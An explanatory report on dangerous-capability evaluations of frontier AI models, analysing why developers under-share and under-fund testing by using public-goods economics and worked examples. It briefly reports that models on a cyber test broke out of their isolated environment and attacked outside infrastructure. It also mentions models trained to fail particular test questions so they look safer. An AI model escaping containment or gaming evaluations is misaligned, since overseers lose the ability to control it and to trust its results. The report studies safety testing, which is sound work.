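# Dangerous Capability Evaluation as a Public Good: Why AI Developers Under-Share and Under-Coordinate Testing, and What Could Change It

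## What is a dangerous capability evaluation, and who carries it out?

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as help a person make a biological weapon or break into a company's computers. Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, run these tests before releasing a model and sometimes again afterwards. Government institutes and independent organisations run them too. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and which safeguards to put around it.

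Dangerous capability evaluations usually cover biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out long sequences of actions in ways that might limit human oversight. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) of its first year of work, includes all of these. A capability test measures what a model can do at its best, while a propensity test measures what it tends to do when given a request. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses the term "safety eval" only for propensity tests. The difference matters because a model that refuses every question about viruses may still have the knowledge, and somebody may find a way round the refusal.

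Five hypothetical developers, A to E, each have a new model close to release and need to know whether it would help a novice, someone with almost no laboratory training, do dangerous biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest real counterpart, a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. All of them could use the web, and half could also use the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

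### The stages of an evaluation

An evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend starting earlier, with the decision that the test will inform. From that decision they derive the threat, then the capability the attacker lacks, then the level at which that capability becomes dangerous. Their example is software developers who work at a power plant or similar site and turn against it. These developers can already program and know the site, so testing a model for those skills would be wasted effort. They lack the ability to move from machine to machine inside the network, and the threshold is doing so without standard security software detecting it.

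To evaluate a model's biology capabilities, somebody has to define "novice" and "dangerous." *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon did this for an unreleased model (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A biology novice had passed at least one college-level life sciences course but had not finished a degree in the field, and the imagined attack had to aim at 100 casualties or more. Choices like these take specialists' time and sometimes access to secrets. UK AISI notes that detailed threat models often require highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods, which a private company may not have.

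Next, the evaluators turn the threat into tasks. The cheapest are written questions with a marking scheme. Agent tasks give the model software tools and a goal, often to find a hidden piece of text in a computer system. In red teaming, specialists probe the model themselves. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. "Uplift" here means the change in human performance from having AI, although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term because it presumes an improvement.

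Computer security tasks can be very cheap to build because software can write them and check the answers. In *SecProbe* (2026), a system in which AI agents generate the test items, one task costs about $0.64 to build. In biology, evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they need harmless stand-ins and some reason to believe that success on the stand-in tracks success on the real task. Hong and colleagues used five tasks, from basic pipetting to producing a harmless virus, which together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Test items must also be new to the model. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model whose training data included a task may reproduce the solution from memory. The score then no longer measures the ability to solve a new problem, a loss of value called contamination.

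The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. A determined user who meets a refusal will rewrite the request, add tools or retrain the model, so an evaluation that skips these steps will underestimate the danger. UK AISI's testers vary their prompts, train the model further on the subject, build software that lets it search or retry, and look for ways past its safeguards. To do this properly, they want a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and conversations with the company's own testers. Skilled engineers are expensive, but access to an unreleased model is harder for outsiders to get, because only the developer can grant it. Access also requires security measures, so UK AISI assigns code names to companies and to individual pre-release tests, and restricts each to a named list of staff.

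Tests that need human participants cost far more to run than automated ones. *SecProbe* budgets about $5,000 in computing charges to run nine models on 353 cyber tasks, each under two agent set-ups. Choosing questions carefully can reduce the cost of automated tests further. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on several safety benchmarks, a saving of 97 to 99%. Those benchmarks measure behaviour such as refusal and truthfulness rather than dangerous capabilities, and better questions would not shorten a human trial in which novices need weeks to learn to keep cells alive.

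Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions, and the average participant attended 37, for a total of roughly 22,600 paid hours across all participants. They needed a biosafety level 2 laboratory, the grade above a basic teaching laboratory, and staff to handle samples without revealing who had used a chatbot. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) adds that staff must watch participants directly, both to collect data and to keep them safe. Costs on this scale stop some human research. A researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) had a complete proposal for an estimated $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, but dropped it after losing a grant.

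Grading is the other large expense when a computer cannot check the answers. Gupta and colleagues asked participants to write attack plans instead of doing laboratory work. They invited more than 7,000 people, ended up with 527 usable participants, and had 67 experts grade the plans without knowing which writers had used the model. At least two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorism or security read each plan. About a third of the participants wrote two plans, which makes about 700 plans and at least 2,800 gradings. The Amazon team itself says that relying on experts constrains cost and scale, and suggests that AI systems could do a first pass.

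Evaluators also have to work within release schedules. UK AISI tests in tiers, starting with automated tests that take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. It begins a full examination only if these tests turn up something worrying. The full examination includes expert red teaming, and perhaps a human study, and takes several weeks.

Interpretation, the last stage, costs little but is easy to get wrong. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). This is only weak evidence that chatbots don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%, and because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that chatbots raised the success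 rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In a separate study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve entirely on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone. The models often did better by themselves than the novices did using them, so the novices were not drawing on the models' full capabilities.

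Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes asking of every evaluation what the experimenters measured and which claims that supports. Asking this resolves most of the apparent conflict, because one team measured answers and the other measured practical work in a laboratory. Neither measured what a skilled and patient attacker could extract. The choice of threshold matters just as much. Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that a model gives "material uplift" only if the improvement is statistically significant and covers at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with the model's help. Only the radiological domain met that test. But experts rated some of the model's instructions as expert-level in all four domains, from 19% of conversations in biology to 69% in chemistry, so a rule based on expert-level instruction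 alone would have flagged all four.

### Methods and findings

An evaluation produces two valuable things, a method and a finding. The method is reusable and consists of the threat model, tasks, software, grading rules and elicitation techniques. The finding is what the test showed about a particular model, or about models in general.

The Amazon study shows how quickly a finding can go out of date. After the radiological result, the company trained the model against the problem, updated its content filter, and ran the same framework again. The model no longer crossed the thresholds, so the second finding replaced the first within a single release process. Methods last longer but also need updating, and Gupta and colleagues expect to recalibrate their scoring rules and thresholds as models improve.

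Hong and colleagues have published their registered protocol, statistical plan and analysis code. Developer B could therefore reuse the design to test its own model, but would still have to pay for the laboratory and the volunteers. The published result is less directly useful to B because it concerns models available in the summer of 2025. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had already moved from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. Some findings apply more widely. Models that beat experts on written biology benchmarks helped novices much less in the laboratory than their scores would lead one to expect, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single chatbot. All five developers can take this into account when interpreting their own benchmark scores.

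Suppose, with invented figures, that designing a good biology evaluation costs $2 million and applying it to one model costs another $500,000. Five developers each working alone would spend a total of $12.5 million. If one designed the method and all five used it, the total would be $4.5 million, and each would still have a finding about its own model.

### Who does the testing

Developers have the most access to their own models, including unreleased versions and the results of internal tests, and they alone decide what to release. They do not have the same access to their competitors' models.

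Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both the developers and government. They can bring independence and specialist skill, but they see only what the developer agrees to show them. They also sign contracts with the companies they test. A California legislator quoted in Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) had heard from evaluators who felt they had to be careful if they wanted to be let back in. A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to internal systems. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in September 2026, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Critics told Krywko that evaluators who share an office with staff will find it hard to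 criticise them. OpenAI has since announced a pilot, but it looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Government institutes can combine testing with national security information that no company holds, and can brief ministers and agencies on what they find. One such institute, UK AISI, works with AI companies to test their models before release. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is in the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

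Philanthropic funders pay for work that no customer has ordered. They have no models of their own and no right to see anyone else's, so they influence testing by choosing which projects to fund. Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation helped fund the laboratory trial, together with the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that large AI developers finance. Staff from six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also helped with its design or operations.

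### The economic terms and the argument

Economists sort goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich. It is excludable if the supplier can stop people from using it, as a cinema does with anyone who has no ticket. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. For example, a street lamp lights the pavement for every passer-by, regardless of who paid for it. A club good is non-rival but excludable, like a television channel that only subscribers can watch.

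An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the neighbour's apple trees. Free-riding means benefiting from a good that others provide while contributing little or nothing, as when a flatmate enjoys a clean kitchen but never cleans it.

Evaluation can be treated as an economic problem because it benefits outsiders, so each actor does too little of it, shares too little of it and leaves gaps. Suppose that A, one of five developers, pays for a thorough biology evaluation. A learns whether its own model is safe to release. The other four developers gain if they can use the method, governments gain a clearer picture of the danger, and the public gains if the test stops a release that would have helped an attacker. A bears the whole cost but counts only its own share of the benefit, so it stops testing sooner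 than everyone affected would wish. The other four have a reason to wait for A to go first, and A has a reason to keep its method from competitors and an awkward finding from everybody. Because each developer picks its own tests, all five may build nearly the same biology evaluation while no one examines some other danger.

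## Are evaluation methods and findings really public goods?

The parts of Developer A's biology evaluation don't all belong in the same economic category. Each part's category depends on how rival and how excludable it is. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) traces the definition of a public good to Paul Samuelson's 1954 work on public spending. It adds that Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, who sorted goods into a two-by-two grid, stressed that both properties vary in degree. One box of the grid holds common-pool resources, such as fish stocks, which are rival but hard to keep people from using. Published test items have a lot in common with these resources.

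The people and equipment behind an evaluation are ordinary private goods. A virologist who spends a day writing test questions for one developer can't spend that day writing them for another. The work produces information, which the developer can keep secret, but publishing it online is close to irreversible.

### Threat models, software and findings

The outline of a threat model is clearly a public good once published. If developer B reads developer A's description of a novice who wants to make a pathogen, A still has the description. Amazon has published its definition of a biology novice, and B could adopt it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard under which developers would state the threat model behind each chemical or biological test.

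The details that make a threat model precise are harder to share. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the relevant data is often classified, particularly where it concerns states' use of AI. Researchers who carry out or publish a study of how AI could help with weapons also risk breaking national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. The law can therefore keep this information from outsiders even if the researchers would prefer to publish it.

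Evaluation software comes closest to the textbook public good. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers a similar package called Project Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, used both in a pilot exercise, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* One institute can use the software without leaving less for another, and Bucknall's team thinks general software of this kind probably reveals no sensitive national information. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that, unlike clean air, shared tools need people to build and maintain them.

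General findings are also non-rival. Zhang and colleagues reported how much AI helped novices with biology problems, and one government's use of that result doesn't make it less useful to another. They worried that the paper might draw attention to what models make possible, so they published aggregate results and left out operational detail. They chose to publish because withholding the findings would have hidden a changing risk from the people who design safeguards.

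A finding about one model is just as non-rival, but its owner can more easily keep it private. Before release, A may be the only organisation able to run the test and discover the result. A can also share the result with only a few organisations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with specific outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. Findings shared this way are a club good, because each institute can read them without using them up, while the public sees less.

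Publishing a score doesn't always make the whole finding public. McCaslin and colleagues found that developers' reports frequently leave out basic facts about method. They cite OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI tested the model on ProtocolQA, a published set of questions about laboratory procedures, but changed the format from multiple choice to open-ended answers. It had a good reason, which was to make the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the score properly unless they know exactly what changed.

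### Why test items wear out

Test questions seem as easy to share as software. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a Meta coding model, used the Virology Capabilities Test and other outside question sets alongside a test of Meta's own. Across all these tests, the model performed at or below the level of comparable open models. A few months later, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used 107 text-only questions from the virology test's second version, released in July 2026, and reported that its model was among the highest performers. Both developers could use questions that virology specialists had already written and reviewed. A drawback of the new version is that scores from before and after the change don't come from the same questions.

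Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why a test needs new questions at all. In their model, an item's power to tell stronger models from weaker ones is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best current models, and z is the item's exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The function φ has a single peak at zero, so an item best distinguishes between leading models when its difficulty is close to c. They all answer much easier items correctly and fail much harder ones. Exposure measures how predictable the item has become, perhaps because models saw it or a close variant in training, or because developers tuned their systems to the format or scoring rule. At z = 1, the item no longer distinguishes between models at all.

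The validity of the whole test, B, is the sum of d across all the items, weighted by each item's importance. A model's score is its true quality, plus any systematic bias, plus random noise divided by B. Suppose, with invented figures, that A writes 100 equally weighted questions exactly at the frontier, and that φ is a bell curve of height 1, φ(x) = e^(−x²/2). While the questions are secret, B is 100. If A publishes them and exposure rises to 0.5, B falls to 50. If the frontier then moves one unit beyond the questions, φ drops to about 0.61 and B to about 30, so the random noise in each score is more than three times what it was when B was 100. If the questions had stayed secret, B would be about 61 after the same move.

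Publishing raises z because developers train models on text from the web. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the next crawl may contaminate a benchmark that is clean today. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes how a popular benchmark becomes less reliable even when developers act in good faith. Researchers keep the techniques that raise its scores, and over time those techniques fit the benchmark better than the skill it is meant to measure.

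Esposito and Zhang's model needs some adjustment for dangerous capabilities, because they care about telling frontier models apart, whereas A wants to know whether its model crosses a danger threshold. A question that every leading model answers correctly can't rank them, but it may still show that all of them have crossed the threshold. Exposure of the questions is the more serious problem. A model that has memorised the answers will look more dangerous than it is. Worse, a model will look safer than it is if its developer trained it to fail those particular questions.

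Esposito and Zhang appear to contradict themselves. They describe a good frontier benchmark as "non-excludable and non-rival once used as a public standard", but in their own equation items lose value through exposure. The two claims are compatible if we distinguish reading a score from exposing an item. A thousand officials can read A's virology score without making it less informative for the next reader. But if B trains on A's questions, C, D and E can learn less about B's model from them, and A may learn less too. Published items are therefore closer to a common-pool resource, such as a fish stock, than to a public good, such as a street lamp.

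Running an item falls somewhere in between. Ten institutes could put the same question to a model without making the question less useful, as long as nobody kept the text for training. But anyone who tests a model over the internet sends the questions to the company that operates it. Testers can avoid this if they have the model on their own machines. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early prototypes of secure environments that keep test data private.

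### Secret items with open procedures

Esposito and Zhang propose keeping live items secret but disclosing everything around them: who governs the test, how its makers produce items and choose experts, how they check for contamination, and when they retire old questions. In the model, revealing items speeds up the loss of validity, while revealing procedures makes the test's owners more accountable and so improves renewal. Esposito and Zhang assume the direction of both effects and don't estimate their size. They also want the owners to be independent of the companies under test, because a developer in control of secret items could choose ones that favor its own models.

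The argument for publishing test items is that secrecy hides bad questions as well as good ones. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that developers and benchmark authors publish items and individual responses by default, and presents an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to show that this is feasible. In one old deduction test, with 1,000 questions about which animals fear which, the statistical pattern in models' answers divided the questions largely by which animal was the correct answer. Some of the score apparently reflected a tendency to answer "wolf", which the total score alone could not have revealed.

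On contamination, the same paper argues that developers can filter known questions out of their training data, but this helps only if they choose to. The paper also accepts secret held-out items, access for verified users, and release after an embargo, which leaves little difference between the two positions. Vetted researchers could inspect items still in use, and everyone could see them once they were retired. Biology and cyber tests may need a further exception. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, but a question built around a workable attack would still be dangerous after it was retired.

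Secrecy also protects items less than one might expect. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, identify five routes by which a model can reach an answer without the ability that the test is supposed to measure:

- The model saw the item itself in training.
- It saw the source from which the author wrote the item.
- It learned the outcome of an event that the item asks it to predict.
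- It saw so many similar items that it can follow the template.
- It found the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

Keeping the item secret closes only the first route. In July 2026, models taking a cyber test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked outside infrastructure, though accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. As Angulo and colleagues recognise, how much the other routes matter depends on what A claims to measure. If A only wants to know whether its model has dangerous virology knowledge, a model that learned it from published papers has the capability A is testing for. But if A claims to measure original reasoning, learning from those papers invalidates the result.

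A secret test can also go wrong by measuring something slightly different from the public test it replaces. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market of six AI providers and 51 groups of customers, with 13 benchmarks. In runs where language models made the providers' decisions, moving from public to private items narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on ten benchmarks and widened it on three. One of the three was a clinical test meant mainly to measure knowledge. Its hidden items gave more credit for reasoning, at which the simulated providers were strong, so scores rose without any gain for customers. The mismatch between public and hidden items was an assumption of the simulation, so the result is a reason to check that secret questions measure the same skill, but little evidence of how often real ones fail to. The simulation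 also leaves out developers' internal safety tests.

Even well-kept test questions need replacing as models improve. Esposito and Zhang expect each replacement to cost more than the last, because fewer and fewer people can write a question that the best models fail, and they argue that private producers will spend too little on replacements. Their data come from micro1, a commercial platform that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation, and cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. These people typically earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This fits the idea that such experts are scarce. But the data come from a single company that profits from demand for expert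 labour, and they don't show what a good virology question costs.

### When sharing helps attackers

Elicitation techniques don't wear out in the same way. If A finds a prompt that gets more virology knowledge out of a model, B can use it too and A still has it. But an attacker can also use it, because a way of measuring the most a model can do is usually also a way of getting the most out of it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks and is valuable in evaluations. Some reasoning models now have it built into their standing instructions.

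The economist's two questions don't cover the harm some users can do. A terrorist group's use of a technique leaves just as much of it for everyone else but makes them worse off. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

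Results and scoring methods can be hazardous too. Bucknall's team points out that a numerical measure of a dangerous capability lets someone who wants to build a model with that capability track their progress. Cyber evaluations may also require detailed knowledge of the infrastructure an attacker would target. A detailed finding could show attackers which approach is worth their time, even if it contains no instructions.

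Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share...?*, sorts information by two risks: whether it contains companies' proprietary material, and whether a leak would advance AI capabilities or harm national security. Thurnherr would have UK AISI and its American counterpart share five kinds of information with the international network by default:

- lessons about running an institute, including its strategy and research agenda
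- standards for evaluation
- standards for risk management
- evaluation software
- definitions of an AI incident

Detailed evaluation methods, including their tasks and elicitation techniques, fall into a grey area that calls for case-by-case decisions. So do preliminary research, risk forecasts, and findings about models already on the market. Thurnherr would not give the network pre-release findings, access to unreleased models, proprietary information such as model weights, or detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, although a close ally might still receive some of this. Pre-release findings move into the grey area once the developer releases the model. By then they are less useful to a competitor, but they can no longer influence the release.

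These are one researcher's judgements, made without data on how often institutes leak information or what harm the leaks cause. Thurnherr recognises that the categories are broad and that results on some topics are much more sensitive than on others. Bucknall's team agrees that evaluation software is safer to share than elicitation methods, but Thurnherr was on that team, so this isn't independent confirmation.

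McCaslin and colleagues suggest a practical compromise. The developer leaves hazardous details out of its public report, gives them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. The conclusion is public, while the supporting detail stays within a small club. Readers still have to trust the club, but they no longer depend on the developer's word alone.

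Blomquist and colleagues describe a broader form of this difficulty, the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for understanding a model's internal workings, for instance, could improve oversight but also help people build riskier applications. They list testing protocols and evaluation frameworks as safety work that is separable from capability research, but list evaluation frameworks that need sophisticated AI reasoning as work that remains entangled with it. Both classifications seem right. Software that records a model's answers reveals little, whereas an AI agent skilled enough to probe another model's hacking ability could probably do some hacking itself. Blomquist's team recommends identifying the separable work and sharing the rest through trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure.

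### Public goods, club goods and secrets

The ultimate benefit of evaluation, a lower risk of catastrophe, is a public good in the strict sense. If a test stops a release that would have led to an epidemic, people in countries with no AI industry also benefit, and nobody can exclude them. Blomquist et al. distinguish a core good of this kind from the tools that help provide it, which may themselves be rival or excludable. A secret test can therefore help provide a public good even though the test itself is not one.

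| Part of an evaluation | Does use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep others out? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model in outline | No | Only before publication | Public good once published |
| Sensitive details of a threat model | No, but wider access adds danger | Yes, and the law may require it | Club good |
| Evaluation software | No | Only by withholding the code | Public good when open-source |
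| Secret test items | Yes, if use exposes them | Yes | Club good that can wear out |
| Published test items | Yes, through training and optimisation | No | Common-pool resource |
| Widely known elicitation techniques | No | No | Public good |
| Elicitation techniques for more dangerous capabilities | No, but wider access adds danger | Yes, while few people know them | Club good |
| Finding about one model | No | Yes, until publication | Private by choice, unless the developer shares it |
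| General finding, without hazardous detail | No | Only before publication | Public good once published |

An evaluation finding that a developer chooses to keep private is still non-rival, because one party's use of it leaves no less for others. The developer could give the finding to every government and competitor and still have all of it. It might lose a commercial advantage by sharing, but that is a reason for secrecy and doesn't make the finding rival.

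Making an evaluation method or finding public also doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish goods that need one breakthrough, those that need many contributions, and those that depend on the weakest participant. Designing a good biology test mostly takes one breakthrough, after which others can copy the test. Protection from dangerous models depends much more on the weakest participant, because an attacker can pick whichever model had the least testing.

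Blomquist's team also sees two dangers in calling AI safety a global public good. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most capable models may feel less responsible for it. And companies that expect to give away whatever they learn may spend less on learning it.

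## Why do developers spend less on shared evaluation than it is worth?

Suppose five developers, A to E, spend a total of G million dollars on better evaluation methods that all of them can use. Each developer pays only its own contribution but gets a benefit that depends on the total, worth 20·ln(G) million dollars in this invented example. The natural logarithm, ln, gives the spending diminishing returns. Each doubling of G is worth about $13.9 million to each developer, so going from $10 million to $20 million is worth as much as going from $20 million to $40 million.

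### The free-rider result

Let g be A's contribution. A's net gain is

20·ln(G) − g

If A contributes another dollar, its benefit rises by 20/G dollars. This is more than a dollar while G is below 20, so A keeps contributing until G reaches 20, where the extra benefit equals the extra cost. The other four developers face the same calculation, so the total settles at $20 million. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer can do better by changing only its own contribution.

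Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, analysed a general model in which people divide their wealth between private spending and a public good. They showed that under very weak assumptions it has exactly one equilibrium. The simpler five-developer example has many, all totalling $20 million, with splits ranging from $4 million each to A paying everything. Even in the general model, it matters surprisingly little which contributors hold the money. If wealth moves from one contributor to another and both keep contributing, the recipient gives more by exactly the amount the other cuts, so the total stays the same (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*).

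If the five developers chose G together, they would count the benefit to all of them. The rule for the efficient amount, which goes back to Samuelson's 1954 work, is to add up what one more dollar of spending is worth to everybody and stop when the sum falls to one dollar. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, provided that the taxes behind the spending don't distort people's other choices. For the five developers, the rule gives

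5 × 20/G = 1, so G = 100

If each developer pays $20 million towards a $100 million budget, each has a net gain of $72.1 million. When they decide separately, each pays $4 million and the net gain is only $55.9 million. They would all prefer the larger budget, but it isn't stable. If A withdraws its $20 million while the others go on paying, G falls to $80 million and A's benefit falls by only $4.5 million, so A is $15.5 million better off. B, C, D and E have the same incentive to withdraw.

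Now add outsiders, such as governments, smaller companies and the public, whose combined benefit is 400·ln(G). The condition becomes

(100 + 400)/G = 1, so G = 500

Developers who decide separately therefore spend 4% of what would be best for everyone, and perfect cooperation among them would raise this only to 20%. But increasing spending from $20 million to $100 million adds about $725 million in net value across developers and outsiders, while a further increase to $500 million adds about $405 million. Cooperation among developers would thus close a sixth of the spending gap but deliver nearly two thirds of the available gain. A different benefit curve would change these proportions, but separate decisions still lead to too little spending under any smooth curve with diminishing returns.

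Adding developers would not increase total spending on shared evaluation. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when contributors are identical and the result depends on the sum of their efforts, total effort stays the same as more join, while the total that would be best for the group rises. Ten developers with the same stakes would still spend $20 million between them, although $200 million would be best for the group.

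### What a producer can capture

Esposito and Zhang reach the same result from the viewpoint of a single organisation that produces a benchmark. Society would like it to choose the investment I that maximises

V(B) − C(I)

where B is the benchmark's validity, V is the value of that validity to everyone and C is the cost. The producer captures only a share α of the value, which economists call its appropriability, so it maximises

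αV(B) − C(I)

The producer gains only α times what society gains from each extra dollar of investment. It therefore invests too little if α is below 1, V has diminishing returns, and costs rise in the usual way. In the five-developer example, A receives 20 of the 500 units of benefit, so α is 0.04. With the logarithmic V, A's preferred total is exactly α times the social optimum.

A could raise α by selling access to its method, but a price would keep out users who would have cost A almost nothing to serve. Esposito and Zhang don't estimate α for real benchmarks. They list its value, and whether it varies between subjects, as open questions. The seriousness of the problem depends heavily on α. With the same logarithmic benefits, a producer that captured 90% of the value would spend 90% of the ideal amount, a shortfall that few people would consider serious.

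Replacing worn-out test items also gets more expensive as models improve if, as Esposito and Zhang assume, each step up in difficulty costs more than the one before. For example, if cost rose with the square of difficulty, items at levels 1, 2 and 3 would cost 1, 4 and 9 units.

The gap between what developers spend on evaluation and the ideal budget widens if the stakes grow faster for outsiders than for developers. Esposito and Zhang expect the social value of valid tests to grow as AI becomes more consequential. In the five-developer example, developers spend $20 million and the ideal is $500 million. If the outsiders' weight rose from 400 to 900, the ideal would double to $1 billion and developers would still spend $20 million. Higher costs alone would not reduce developers' share of the ideal budget. If the price of evaluation doubled, both budgets would stay the same, but each would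 buy half as much testing.

The assumption that costs will rise is more convincing for biology than for computer security. Biology tests still depend on virologists and laboratories, whereas AI agents can already write and check security tasks cheaply. Replacing security tasks could even get cheaper as models improve.

### One good test or one careless developer

So far, we have assumed that contributions to a public good add up to a total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they can combine in other ways. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for a cure and one success is enough. With a weakest-link good, only the smallest counts, as when islanders each maintain a stretch of sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point.

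Evaluation methods are mostly best-shot goods, while the testing of each model is closer to a weakest-link good. Some evaluation work really does add up, such as writing more items for a shared pool or covering more kinds of attack. The same invented benefits give different results in the three cases:

| How contributions combine | Developers decide separately | Five developers decide together | Outsiders' benefit also counts |
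|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $20 million in total | $100 million in total | $500 million in total |
| Best shot | One developer spends $20 million | One developer spends $100 million | One developer spends $500 million |
| Weakest link | Up to $20 million each | $20 million each | $100 million each |

In the best-shot case, five separate $4 million tests don't amount to one $20 million test. In the stable outcome, one developer spends $20 million and the rest spend nothing. If A pays, its net gain is $39.9 million, while each of the others gains $59.9 million. Every developer therefore has a $20 million incentive to wait for another to pay. If A and B both pay for a test without knowing about each other, they spend $40 million in total and the group still has nothing better than a $20 million test.

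Hirshleifer found that the shortfall tends to be worse for best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts, than for goods where contributions add up. In Varian's simpler model, which ignores differences in wealth, the total contributed is the same in both cases. But Varian agrees that this total is too low, and that only the contributor with the most to gain relative to its costs will pay.

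Underspending looks like less of a problem for weakest-link goods. If the other four developers each spend $15 million on testing their models, A has a reason to match them, because its model would otherwise be the weak point. It has no reason to spend more, because the other models would then be the weak point. Any common level of spending up to $20 million is therefore stable, including the $20 million each that the five would choose together. Hirshleifer found a much smaller shortfall for these goods, and suggested that this explains why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their part.

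That comfort is limited for AI testing, because even when developers match one another exactly, they leave out the benefit to outsiders. In the example, they spend $20 million each when $100 million each would be best. Matching also depends on developers having similar stakes. Suppose E cares much less than the others, and its benefit is only 5·ln(x), where x is the lowest level of testing. E will spend no more than $5 million, and extra spending by the other four will not raise that lowest level. As a group, the five would be best off spending $17 million each. Varian shows that if developers differ in their costs, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more of them join, because each newcomer may be the least careful yet. A might still test its own model thoroughly to avoid blame, but this gives the public little extra protection while E's model is available.

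Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this ranking by having participants contribute one after another under the three rules. The results strongly confirmed the prediction that free-riding would be rarest for weakest-link goods and most common for best-shot goods. If AI developers behave similarly, free-riding will be more common for shared methods than for the testing of individual models.

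### The cost in delayed warning

When evaluators have too few good tests, they may learn late that a model has crossed a danger threshold, or never. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this delay mathematically. They place dangerous capability on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their illustrations, and give each part of the scale a sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect danger at that level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. They assume no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

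For a model that has passed the threshold, the chance that the tests have not detected the crossing is

exp(−S)

where S is the tests' sensitivity added up from the threshold to the model's true level of danger. Early in a crossing S is small, so even good tests may miss it. S grows as models become more dangerous, but only if there are tests for the higher levels.

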